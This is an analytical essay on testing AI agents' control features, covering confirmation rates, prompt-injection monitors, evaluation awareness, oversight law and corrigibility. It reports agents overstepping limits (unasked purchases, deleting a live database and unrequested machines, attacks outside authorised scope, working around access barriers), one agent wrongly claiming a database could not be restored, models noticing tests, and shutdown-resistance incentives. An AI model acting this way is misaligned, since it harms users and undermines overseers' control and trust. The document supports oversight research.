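Recoverability can be measured by, for example, the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and the share of attempted rollbacks that succeed. These measures can reverse a ranking based on failure rates. Suppose one expense agent makes ten mistakes a month, and the employer finds each within an hour and fixes it in another half hour. The accounts then contain an error for at most 15 hours a month. Another agent makes a single mistake, but nobody notices it for three weeks, so the accounts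 are wrong for about 500 hours. If the harm grows with time, the first agent does less damage despite failing ten times as often. When a payment can't be reversed, only the failure rate matters.

Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or passes the task to a person. A benchmark that records only completed tasks would count this as a failure and so reward guessing. But an agent that passed every task to a person would never fail by Pan and colleagues' standard, so a test also has to count how many tasks the agent completes.

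Governability is harder to express as a number. For the expense agent, the employer might check whether it can trace a filed claim back to the receipts, model version and permissions in force at the time. The employer might also delete a traveller's data and check whether a copy remains in the agent's memory. Pan and colleagues want a log that connects each task to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. They have proposed these measures but have not yet scored agents on them. Their case studies cover self-driving cars, a classifier and a simulation of perception errors, where failures are easier to define than in an assistant that handles someone's email.

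## How can a stated control feature be checked against what happens in use?

Pan and colleagues want developers to narrow a reliability claim until evidence can support it. A promise of control needs the same treatment, and checking one takes five steps:

1. Turn the promise into a statement that could prove false.
2. Fix the conditions of the test and its denominator, meaning the set of occasions on which the agent could have failed.
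3. Measure both misses and false alarms.
4. Have somebody independent repeat the test.
5. After release, compare the results with logs and incidents.

The promise that an agent will ask before it makes a purchase is a good test case, because OpenAI has published figures on it since January 2025 and there is a public example of it failing. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's web agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him.

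### A statement that could prove false

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the product, describes the promise as an aim. OpenAI wanted the model to ask the user before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. No purchase could show that OpenAI didn't have this aim, so a tester needs something stricter, perhaps:

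> Before the agent submits an order that commits the user to pay, it shows the item, the seller and the total price. It submits the order only after the user has approved those details.

Under this wording, the agent has to ask before starting a free trial that begins charging after a month, because the trial commits the user to pay. It has to ask again if the price rises at checkout. It also has to ask when a user writes "order me a dozen eggs", because the user has requested a purchase but hasn't approved a price. Other testers might decide these awkward cases differently, but they should decide before they see any results. Otherwise, they can treat every embarrassing purchase as an exception.

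The statement also needs a required success rate. "Always" is realistic if the harness withholds the payment details until the user clicks a button, and a tester can check this in the code. But OpenAI trained the Operator model to ask for confirmation, so the promise depended on the model's behaviour and could be kept only some of the time. OpenAI's newer models also receive a written confirmation policy in their instructions, which is easier to update, but the model still has to follow it.

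### Conditions and denominators

The confirmation policy can greatly reduce unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to cause mistakes. The rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can customise the policy, so a test report should state the instructions given to the agent, as well as the model version, the harness, the websites, and whether anyone was trying to mislead the agent.

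The choice of denominator can change a result just as much. Suppose an agent is supposed to ask before buying. A tester gives it 1,000 shopping tasks, 200 of which end in a purchase, and it buys without asking ten times. The feature failed in 1% of tasks but 5% of purchases. The user needs the second figure, because the other 800 tasks ended without a purchase.

Published rates don't always come with a clear denominator. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was about twice its 18.8% overall rate of misaligned outcomes. One kind of failure can't be more common than all kinds combined, so OpenAI must have calculated the transaction rate on a smaller set of tasks, presumably those that offered an opportunity to pay. That is a sensible denominator, but the results table doesn't show how many such tasks there were.

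### Misses and false alarms

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When an action needed a confirmation, the agent asked for one 92% of the time on average, a measure called "confirmation recall". An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100%, because the measure doesn't count unnecessary requests, and the system card gives no rate for those.

A tester can count both missed and unnecessary approval requests in the same trial. If the agent in the invented example asked for approval before 196 of its 200 purchases, its recall would be 98%. If it also asked in 300 of the tasks that involved no purchase, about 60% of its requests would be unnecessary, and its users would soon approve requests out of habit.

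OpenAI did report both error rates for another of Operator's safeguards, a monitor that pauses the agent when it suspects a prompt injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If attacks were rare, most alarms would still be false. With one attack per 100,000 screens, a million screens would contain ten attacks and set off about 3,400 false alarms. OpenAI had raised the catch rate from 79% to 99% in a day, after a session with hired attackers turned up new attacks. The 99% therefore probably describes attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

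Asking for confirmation also protects users only if they notice the mistake. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the Operator model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 errors, five of them irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

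It doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90% figure. If the agent asks about 92% of its mistakes, confirmations can prevent 90% of all its mistakes only if users catch about 98% of the ones they are shown (0.92 × 0.98 = 0.90), so the figure seems to assume a nearly perfect user. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, confirmations would prevent about 13% of the agent's mistakes. A wrong item in a shopping basket is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, so the reduction for purchases is probably somewhere between 13% and 90%.

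### What a high average leaves open

Users who care about purchases learn little from an average over 20 categories. If the categories had equal weight, Operator could have reached 92% without ever asking before a purchase, as long as it averaged about 97% on the other 19. That is an extreme case, but the January 2025 report gives no separate figure for purchases that would rule it out.

Later reports do. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that a new version of Operator, built on its o3 model, asked before every financial transaction in the test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) a year later:

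| Report | Agent or model | Average or general confirmations | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | Not given |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 version | 94% | 100% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% |

The figures for purchases are much better than the averages, which suggests that OpenAI focused on actions where mistakes cost money. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor. An agent that makes 50 purchases a year and has a 98% chance of asking before each one still has a 64% chance of making at least one that year without asking. If the chance of asking were 92%, the chance of at least one unasked purchase would be 98%.

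The table can't show whether agents have improved. When OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent's result, it also gave new scores for the two versions of Operator, 90.8% and 92.1%. Each was one or two points lower than OpenAI had first reported, presumably because the test or its scoring had changed. That shift is about as large as most of the differences in the table. OpenAI also warned that many of the ChatGPT agent's recorded failures were scoring errors, and that its true rate was therefore higher than 91%.

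How reliable a score of 100% is depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI didn't state for financial transactions. If financial transactions were one of 20 equal categories in the original test, there were about 30 trials of them. An agent that failed to ask before 9% of purchases would still have about a one in 17 chance of passing all 30.

OpenAI's September 2026 test is harder and closer to what users care about. It counts transactions the user had not authorised, whereas the earlier tests counted whether the agent asked. With the confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had a 98% confirmation rate in an earlier test, but neither that figure nor the 7.4% estimates how often it buys things unasked in ordinary use. OpenAI designed the September test to cause mistakes, and ordinary shopping presumably causes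 fewer.

### What does it prove if nothing goes wrong?

Zero failures is the best result a safety test can produce, but it is easy to read too much into it. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 5%. For large *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, the rule of thumb used for the earlier figure for 60 faultless expense claims.

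Anthropic published a result of this kind when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against prompt injections that, outside a test, would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. If the 720 trials were independent, the true success rate of such attacks on each model would be at most about 0.4%.

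But the trials were not independent. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and ran each of them ten times. Repeats of a scenario, like repeats of a command, add less information than new ones would. If *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is

720 / (1 + 9*r*)

If the correlation *r* is 0, all 720 runs count fully and the limit is 0.4%. If *r* is 1, the repeats add no information, so the test has only 72 effective trials and the limit rises to about 4%. An *r* of 0.5 would give about 130 effective trials and a limit of about 2.3%. Suppose 3% of all possible scenarios always worked against a model and the rest never did. A random sample of 72 scenarios would include none of that 3% about 11% of the time, and the tester would then report 0 successes in 720 runs.

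OpenAI describes the same issue in its own work. It calculates the uncertainty of some results by resampling repeated attempts at the same problems, and warns that this can understate the uncertainty when there are few problems, especially when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those it reported on. This made the comparison fairer, since the attacks were not tailored to any of the models compared, but a real attacker would optimise against the model in use. The result therefore bounds the success rate only for attacks like these.

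A result of zero is more informative if other systems fail the same test. In this test, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before Anthropic published the comparison, so it may already have been out of date.

The test gives little evidence about auto mode. With auto mode and permission checks both off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The drop from two to zero with auto mode could easily be chance, so the result is mostly due to the models.

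A model that never fails one test can also fail a similar one often. For its launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible security exercise would attack systems outside its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort in what appears to be the same test, which is another reason to state the conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

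Both tests measured whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, and the results were 0% and 12%. OpenAI cautions that its test involved only two planted services and provides little evidence about other tasks. Results varied similarly in its tests of how Astra reacts to obstacles. When an automatic reviewer had refused an action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal. But when it met an ordinary barrier, such as an error message denying access, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs. Most of those situations had low stakes, but a result for "respects restrictions" should still specify which kind of restriction was tested.

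### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo Research had only three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It found that the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, with this much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

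Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it believes nothing in the test is real. In the UK institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only what it correctly took to be fake, the 12% would be weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But other companies' models have carried out real attacks after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

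One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and kept each conversation up to the last step. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol then each produced a new ending, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. A judging model, asked to pick the real ending from a pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

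Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness. But this exclusion only addresses awareness that a model writes down, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

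Someone testing an agent's purchases could borrow from mystery shopping, in which a hired tester poses as an ordinary customer. An invented shop with three products and a fake card number is easy to recognise as a test. Using a prepaid card to place small, refundable orders with real shops would give the agent fewer clues. Because real orders cost money, the number of trials would be limited, so this would work best as a check on a larger simulated test.

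### Who repeats the test?

A developer that tests its own control feature chooses the tasks, the scoring and which figures to publish, so an independent tester should repeat the test on the product customers get, using new tasks the developer hasn't seen. Trajectory Labs met part of this standard by keeping its scenarios from Anthropic and testing publicly available versions of Claude Code and Codex. But Anthropic commissioned the work and announced the results. Trajectory Labs also connected the agents to the browser with its own software, so the test left out any protections in the companies' browser extensions.

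Unless a law or a customer requires an audit, outsiders mostly have to rely on what makers disclose. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, academic researchers' 2026 survey of 30 agents, records that OpenAI trained the agent to resist prompt injections and refuse harmful tasks. It refers readers to OpenAI's system card for details. Readers can confirm from the entry that OpenAI has described these safeguards, but someone would still have to test whether they work.

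Most makers disclose less than OpenAI. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. A company that publishes a 98% confirmation rate can therefore attract more criticism than one that publishes nothing, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

The makers of agents have no common, independently verified test of whether their products ask before they buy. OpenAI uses its own tasks and revises them, and it warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. A buyer choosing between two shopping agents therefore can't use these scores to decide which asks more reliably. A useful shared benchmark would keep its tasks secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train on them. It would also report results for purchases separately and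 include false alarms.

### Logs after release

Once people use the product, its records allow a more direct check. For every purchase, the log should show what the agent displayed, what the user answered and when the order was sent. The harness should write this log, because an agent that doesn't recognise an action as a purchase won't record it as one.

Payment records provide an independent check on whether agents get approval before they buy. An employer whose agents buy supplies could give them a separate card and match every charge on the statement with an approval in the log. Any charge without an earlier approval is a miss, and dividing the misses by the total number of charges gives the miss rate. Software can match every charge, but a person would still need to read a sample to see whether the approved item and price were the ones the company paid for. Suppose three approvals in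 a random sample of 600 described the wrong order. The estimated error rate would be 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.1% to 1.5%, or about 20 to 290 cases in 20,000 purchases.

Makers can use their logs to check their tests in a similar way. OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT with what the model had done there. The simulated rates of various kinds of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That is too imprecise to distinguish models that differ only slightly, but precise enough to detect a large change. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep more often than its predecessor, and monitoring of real internal use found increases similar in size to those predicted. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its methods.

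### What incidents can show

Incidents are the most vivid evidence that a stated control feature has failed. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, publicly described the first case below while it was happening to him. OpenAI reported the second, which arose from its own staff's use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the third. Reuters reported the fourth in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal.

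| Case | The promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | The agent follows an instruction to change nothing | It deleted a live company database, then wrongly told the user that he could not restore it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI, 2026 | The agent deletes only what the user has named | It could not find three virtual machines that the user wanted deleted, so it cleared out three others without asking |
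| OpenAI's agents in a security test, July 2026 | Isolation keeps agents inside the test | Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The agent stays within its authorised scope | It did not do so reliably in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved the planned release |

The controls failed in different ways. Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction, which the agent could ignore, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. In the second case, the user had given a precise permission, and the agent replaced its contents when they didn't fit. In the third, the limit itself did not hold. OpenAI found the fourth failure in testing, before the public could use the model. That failure also showed that GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% in the test of authorised scope didn't carry over to its successor.

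A single incident is enough to disprove a promise that a system will always do something. Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking, so it did not always ask. But the purchase is consistent with OpenAI's published rate of 92%, which implies that Operator would fail to ask about 80 times in 1,000.

Incident reports alone can't show how often a control fails because, as with incident counts for self-driving cars, that also requires a measure of use. The reported incidents are also unrepresentative. Fowler had a newspaper column and Lemkin had a large online following, while someone who finds an unwanted 12-dollar charge may just cancel the order. A rise in reports may only mean that journalists have become more interested. But incidents are useful for deciding what to test next. OpenAI built its test of authorised scope after the attack on Hugging Face, and a purchase test should now include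 requests like Fowler's, in which the user asks the agent only to find something.

### Giving each choice a testable condition

Rates describe an agent's behaviour over many purchases. To check a single purchase, an outsider would have to know why the agent made it. The agent can always give a reason, but it may have written whatever was most likely to satisfy the reader. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a position paper from October, proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone differently, in a form that a third party can test. The paper defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. If a choice has no such condition, either stated or recoverable from its reasons, it looks the same as a rubber stamp on the record.

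His format for recording a choice includes the options, the recommendation, the reason for it, the degree of confidence, and the evidence or change that would reverse it. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to 15 dollars on groceries without asking. The agent buys eggs for 9 dollars and records that it considered asking first, that the order was within the limit, and that it would have asked if the total with fees had exceeded 15 dollars.

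Lumbroso would test such a record in two stages. First, a reader who sees only the record predicts what the agent would do if a detail changed. For example, the reader might predict that it would ask before buying if the total were 31 dollars, but would still buy if the egg carton were a different colour. Then the tester reruns the same version of the model on the original instructions, once unchanged and once with each alteration, without showing it the record. If it buys at 31 dollars without asking, the stated condition may not have affected its decision. If the different carton makes it stop and ask, it may have had a reason that it didn't record. Either mismatch could also come from missing context or random variation, so the tester should repeat the runs and treat a mismatch as grounds for investigation.

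The proposal has a good answer to the objection that models don't always give their real reasons, because the tester can check the record against the agent's behaviour instead of having to believe it. This makes the test a practical version of the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change. A successful prediction shows that the record is a good guide to what the agent does, but it doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice.

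Lumbroso acknowledges that nobody has run the test yet, and his examples come mostly from his own projects. Reversal conditions are also easy to write badly. When he audited ten from his own practice, all ten included the consequence of being wrong, but none included what would change the decision. "If this is wrong, the user loses 31 dollars" is true of the eggs, but a tester couldn't use it to predict when the agent would ask. Agents can also omit consequential choices from the record, which leaves the tester with no condition to examine.

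## Who has to make oversight work, and what do rules require?

Testing can show that a control feature failed, but it can't show who should have made it work. At present, most of that burden falls on users. Mitchell and colleagues observe that industry guidelines, policy recommendations and messages in the products tell users to audit outputs, review claims and double-check for mistakes. The same products offer almost none of the mechanisms users need to do this well. Users also have two jobs at once. An employee who delegates her expenses to an agent wants them filed quickly, but she is also supposed to stop the agent if it goes wrong.

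Passi and Singh argue that builders and policymakers rely on users to keep AI agents safe without giving those users the authority or resources to do so. If Passi and Singh are right, an approval prompt may do little to protect the user, but it still records that the user approved.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who have limited control over an automated system but bear much of the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, while the technology itself looks sound.

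One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired.

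Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Still, American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

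Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is partly to blame. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver had been looking down, possibly at her phone. The car's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic brakes that came with the car. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and the driver faced possible criminal charges.

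The person closest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months establishing the manufacturer's responsibility before the public heard of it. She chose her cases to explain a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, which can influence court decisions but are distinct from them.

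Users of AI agents are in a similar position to the operators and pilots. If an employee approves a command that deletes a database, the log will record her name and the time, but probably not that this was her sixtieth approval prompt of the day or that the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

### Who chose the tools and permissions?

Developers can reply that they don't decide how people use their agents. Users and deployers choose the tools, data and permissions. An employer that gives an expense agent the administrator password for its accounting system can't reasonably blame the developer for everything the agent does with it. The employer also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which folder contains the only copy of the payroll.

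This reply works only to the extent that the choice was real. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that authority to act for someone should not come from default settings or from broad acceptance of a platform's terms. Users should be able to decide which activities they delegate, and to change or withdraw that permission later. If the accounting software offers only one password that opens everything, the employer could choose only between giving an agent too much access and having no agent. If a developer switches its users to an automatic reviewer by default, users who never open the settings have not chosen it.

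The reply therefore leaves the developer with a share of the responsibility. The duty to prevent a failure seems to fit best with whoever could have prevented it most easily and knew enough to do so. That is often the developer when the failure comes from a confusing prompt, and the deployer when it comes from an unnecessary password.

### What it took to find the shortcut

The fruit-fly experiment Passi and Singh observed shows how much a person needs to check an agent's work effectively. The computational biology laboratory was testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks using methods scientists would accept. One agent passed the walking-speed test even though it had used a single fly's data for the whole group.

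Checking the answer was not enough, because an agent can get the right answer by luck. Suppose five flies walk at average speeds of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres per second, for a group average of 14. An agent that measures only the third fly gets the right answer, but one that measures only the fifth gets an answer 29% too high. A scientist who sees only "14" can't tell whether the agent used the proper method, and the same shortcut may fail on the next set of flies.

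To find the shortcut, the team needed a record of how the agent got from the data to the result, and someone who knew that the laboratory's norm was to average each fly first. It also needed time and a reason to examine a run that had already passed. The team had that reason because its job was to study agents. A biologist who just wanted the speeds would have had less reason to look.

Describing the method in advance only partly solves the problem. The team argued about how much to put in the agent's instructions, because very detailed ones could give away the solution and make the agent look more competent than it was. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones raised costs by making it use more computing. Other scientists would also word the task differently, and Passi and Singh don't think scientists should have to spell out every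 step.

They conclude that builders and deployers have to share the work. Their main recommendations fit together roughly like this:

| What oversight needs | Builder's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A way to trace results | Let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it | Secure access to logs and the right to an independent review before adopting the agent |
| Usable limits | Provide detailed settings and explain what each one does | Decide who can stop the agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun |
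| People who notice failures | Show cues that suit the task and the user's expertise | Provide time, training and staff who know the subject |

Passi and Singh also want deployers to define in advance what counts as an incident. By their definition, the one-fly result should count because the method was wrong, even though nothing was deleted or leaked. A company that records only visible damage would miss it.

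Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit from the output being approved. A traveller who approves her own expense claim fails this condition because she gains from any error in her favour. They also want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Neither group has tested its full set of recommendations. This division of responsibilities also leaves a gap for people who use agents privately. They have no deployer to negotiate for logs or provide training, so the builder has to do more for them.

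### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned part of this division into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers should build some oversight measures into the system and, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, can identify others for the deployer to carry out. Deployers must assign competent, trained people to oversight, according to SAIG's guide to the Act.

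The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable these overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the rest as the ability to intervene and to reverse, override or disregard what the system produces. A stop button alone would not meet these requirements, because overseers must also understand the system.

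The article also names automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A person can be aware of a bias and still have it, so a training session might satisfy this requirement without helping overseers catch more errors.

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and a system isn't high-risk merely because it is an agent. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. The rules also cover AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that files taxi receipts probably would not, even if it could cause a large financial loss.

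None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

Once Article 14 applies, it could protect overseers or expose them to blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* expects that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. This is fair if the instructions were realistic. But if they required one person to review 500 decisions a day carefully, they would mainly help the provider blame that person. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet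 their requirements.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws and proposals, on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use, for example to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies call for, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

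His second argument is that when a policy assumes oversight works, officials can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails. Detroit's police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief was responsible for the decision to use the technology at all.

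Green finds a similar problem in a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in sentencing. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

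His remedy has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. Developers could run these experiments on members of the public in a laboratory, then on the professionals who would use the system. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could adopt the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

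The evidence doesn't support abandoning human oversight entirely, and Green doesn't propose that. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in which staff corrected many of the tool's errors, and he says it's an open question whether better design would help. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues also suggests that better prompts help. The systems Green studied mostly give a prediction for one decision, whereas an agent may take dozens of actions in a row. That probably makes oversight harder, but his studies don't measure how much harder.

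The first stage would transfer easily to a private company, but the second would not, because a company has no electorate to approve its expense agent. Before giving an agent access to payments, an employer could have its own accountants supervise a trial with planted errors. If they caught only one in seven errors, the employer would have to improve the oversight or withhold access, and could not simply write "human review" in its policy.

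### Singapore, Illinois and NIST

Singapore launched a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes its four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including one that deploys an expense agent. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) mentions approval checkpoints and a clear allocation of responsibilities among the framework's measures.

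The regulator behind Singapore's framework also recognises the weakness of human oversight checkpoints. Fintech News Singapore reports its warning that users may trust a system too much because it has performed reliably in the past. But the framework is guidance, and the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes its measures as recommendations. Most of them are features and procedures that should exist. Guidance on showing that they work is less developed, and Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that the government invited organisations to submit examples of good practice in safety testing and monitoring.

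An audit, such as the one required by Illinois's law of July 2026, produces evidence, but what that evidence proves depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its written safety procedures can establish whether staff follow them, but a company could pass that audit even if almost everyone clicks through its approval prompt. To find out whether the procedures prevent harm, the auditor would have to test them, for example by checking how many planted errors the overseers catch.

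Auditors also need an agreed test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, which could eventually supply one. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, so they don't by themselves require developers to offer a control feature or prove that it works. They matter more when a law or a customer's contract refers to them. Auditors could easily check compliance with a standard that only required a confirmation prompt before purchases, but they wouldn't learn how often the prompt appears when it should or whether users notice a wrong price. A standard that specified how to measure both would let auditors check more than the developer's own description.

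## Are there limits in principle to controlling a capable agent?

Audits and standards help only if people can correct an agent once they find a fault in it. Today a company can usually withdraw a model, change its harness or revoke its credentials. Some researchers expect this to get harder as agents become more capable, and a few argue that nobody could fully control a very capable one. Most of their arguments concern idealised machines, so researchers disagree about how far the arguments apply to real agents.

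### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, from the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new agents it creates must also be corrigible.

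Pursuing a goal can give an agent a reason to resist control. Suppose an expense agent's only goal is to file as many claims as possible. It will file fewer if its employer switches it off, so preventing the shutdown serves the goal, even if the agent has no instinct for survival. The agent would still have a reason to resist correction if it knew that its employer had meant to set a different goal, because it would file fewer claims with the corrected goal. Sakana AI's research agent did something similar on a small scale when it tried to extend its own time limit.

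One obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points, there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button first, and blocking the button costs the agent 1 point. With these invented numbers, the agent can expect the following scores:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get somebody to press it |
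|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent does best by blocking the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent does best by provoking a shutdown, perhaps by deliberately doing something alarming. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the reward equals the value of continuing, which changes as the work goes well or badly.

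Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a method that keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not it is shut down. In the version they analyse, the agent would not give up even a tiny part of its score to make sure that its subagents also obey a shutdown command. This would be a serious flaw in products that hand work to subagents.

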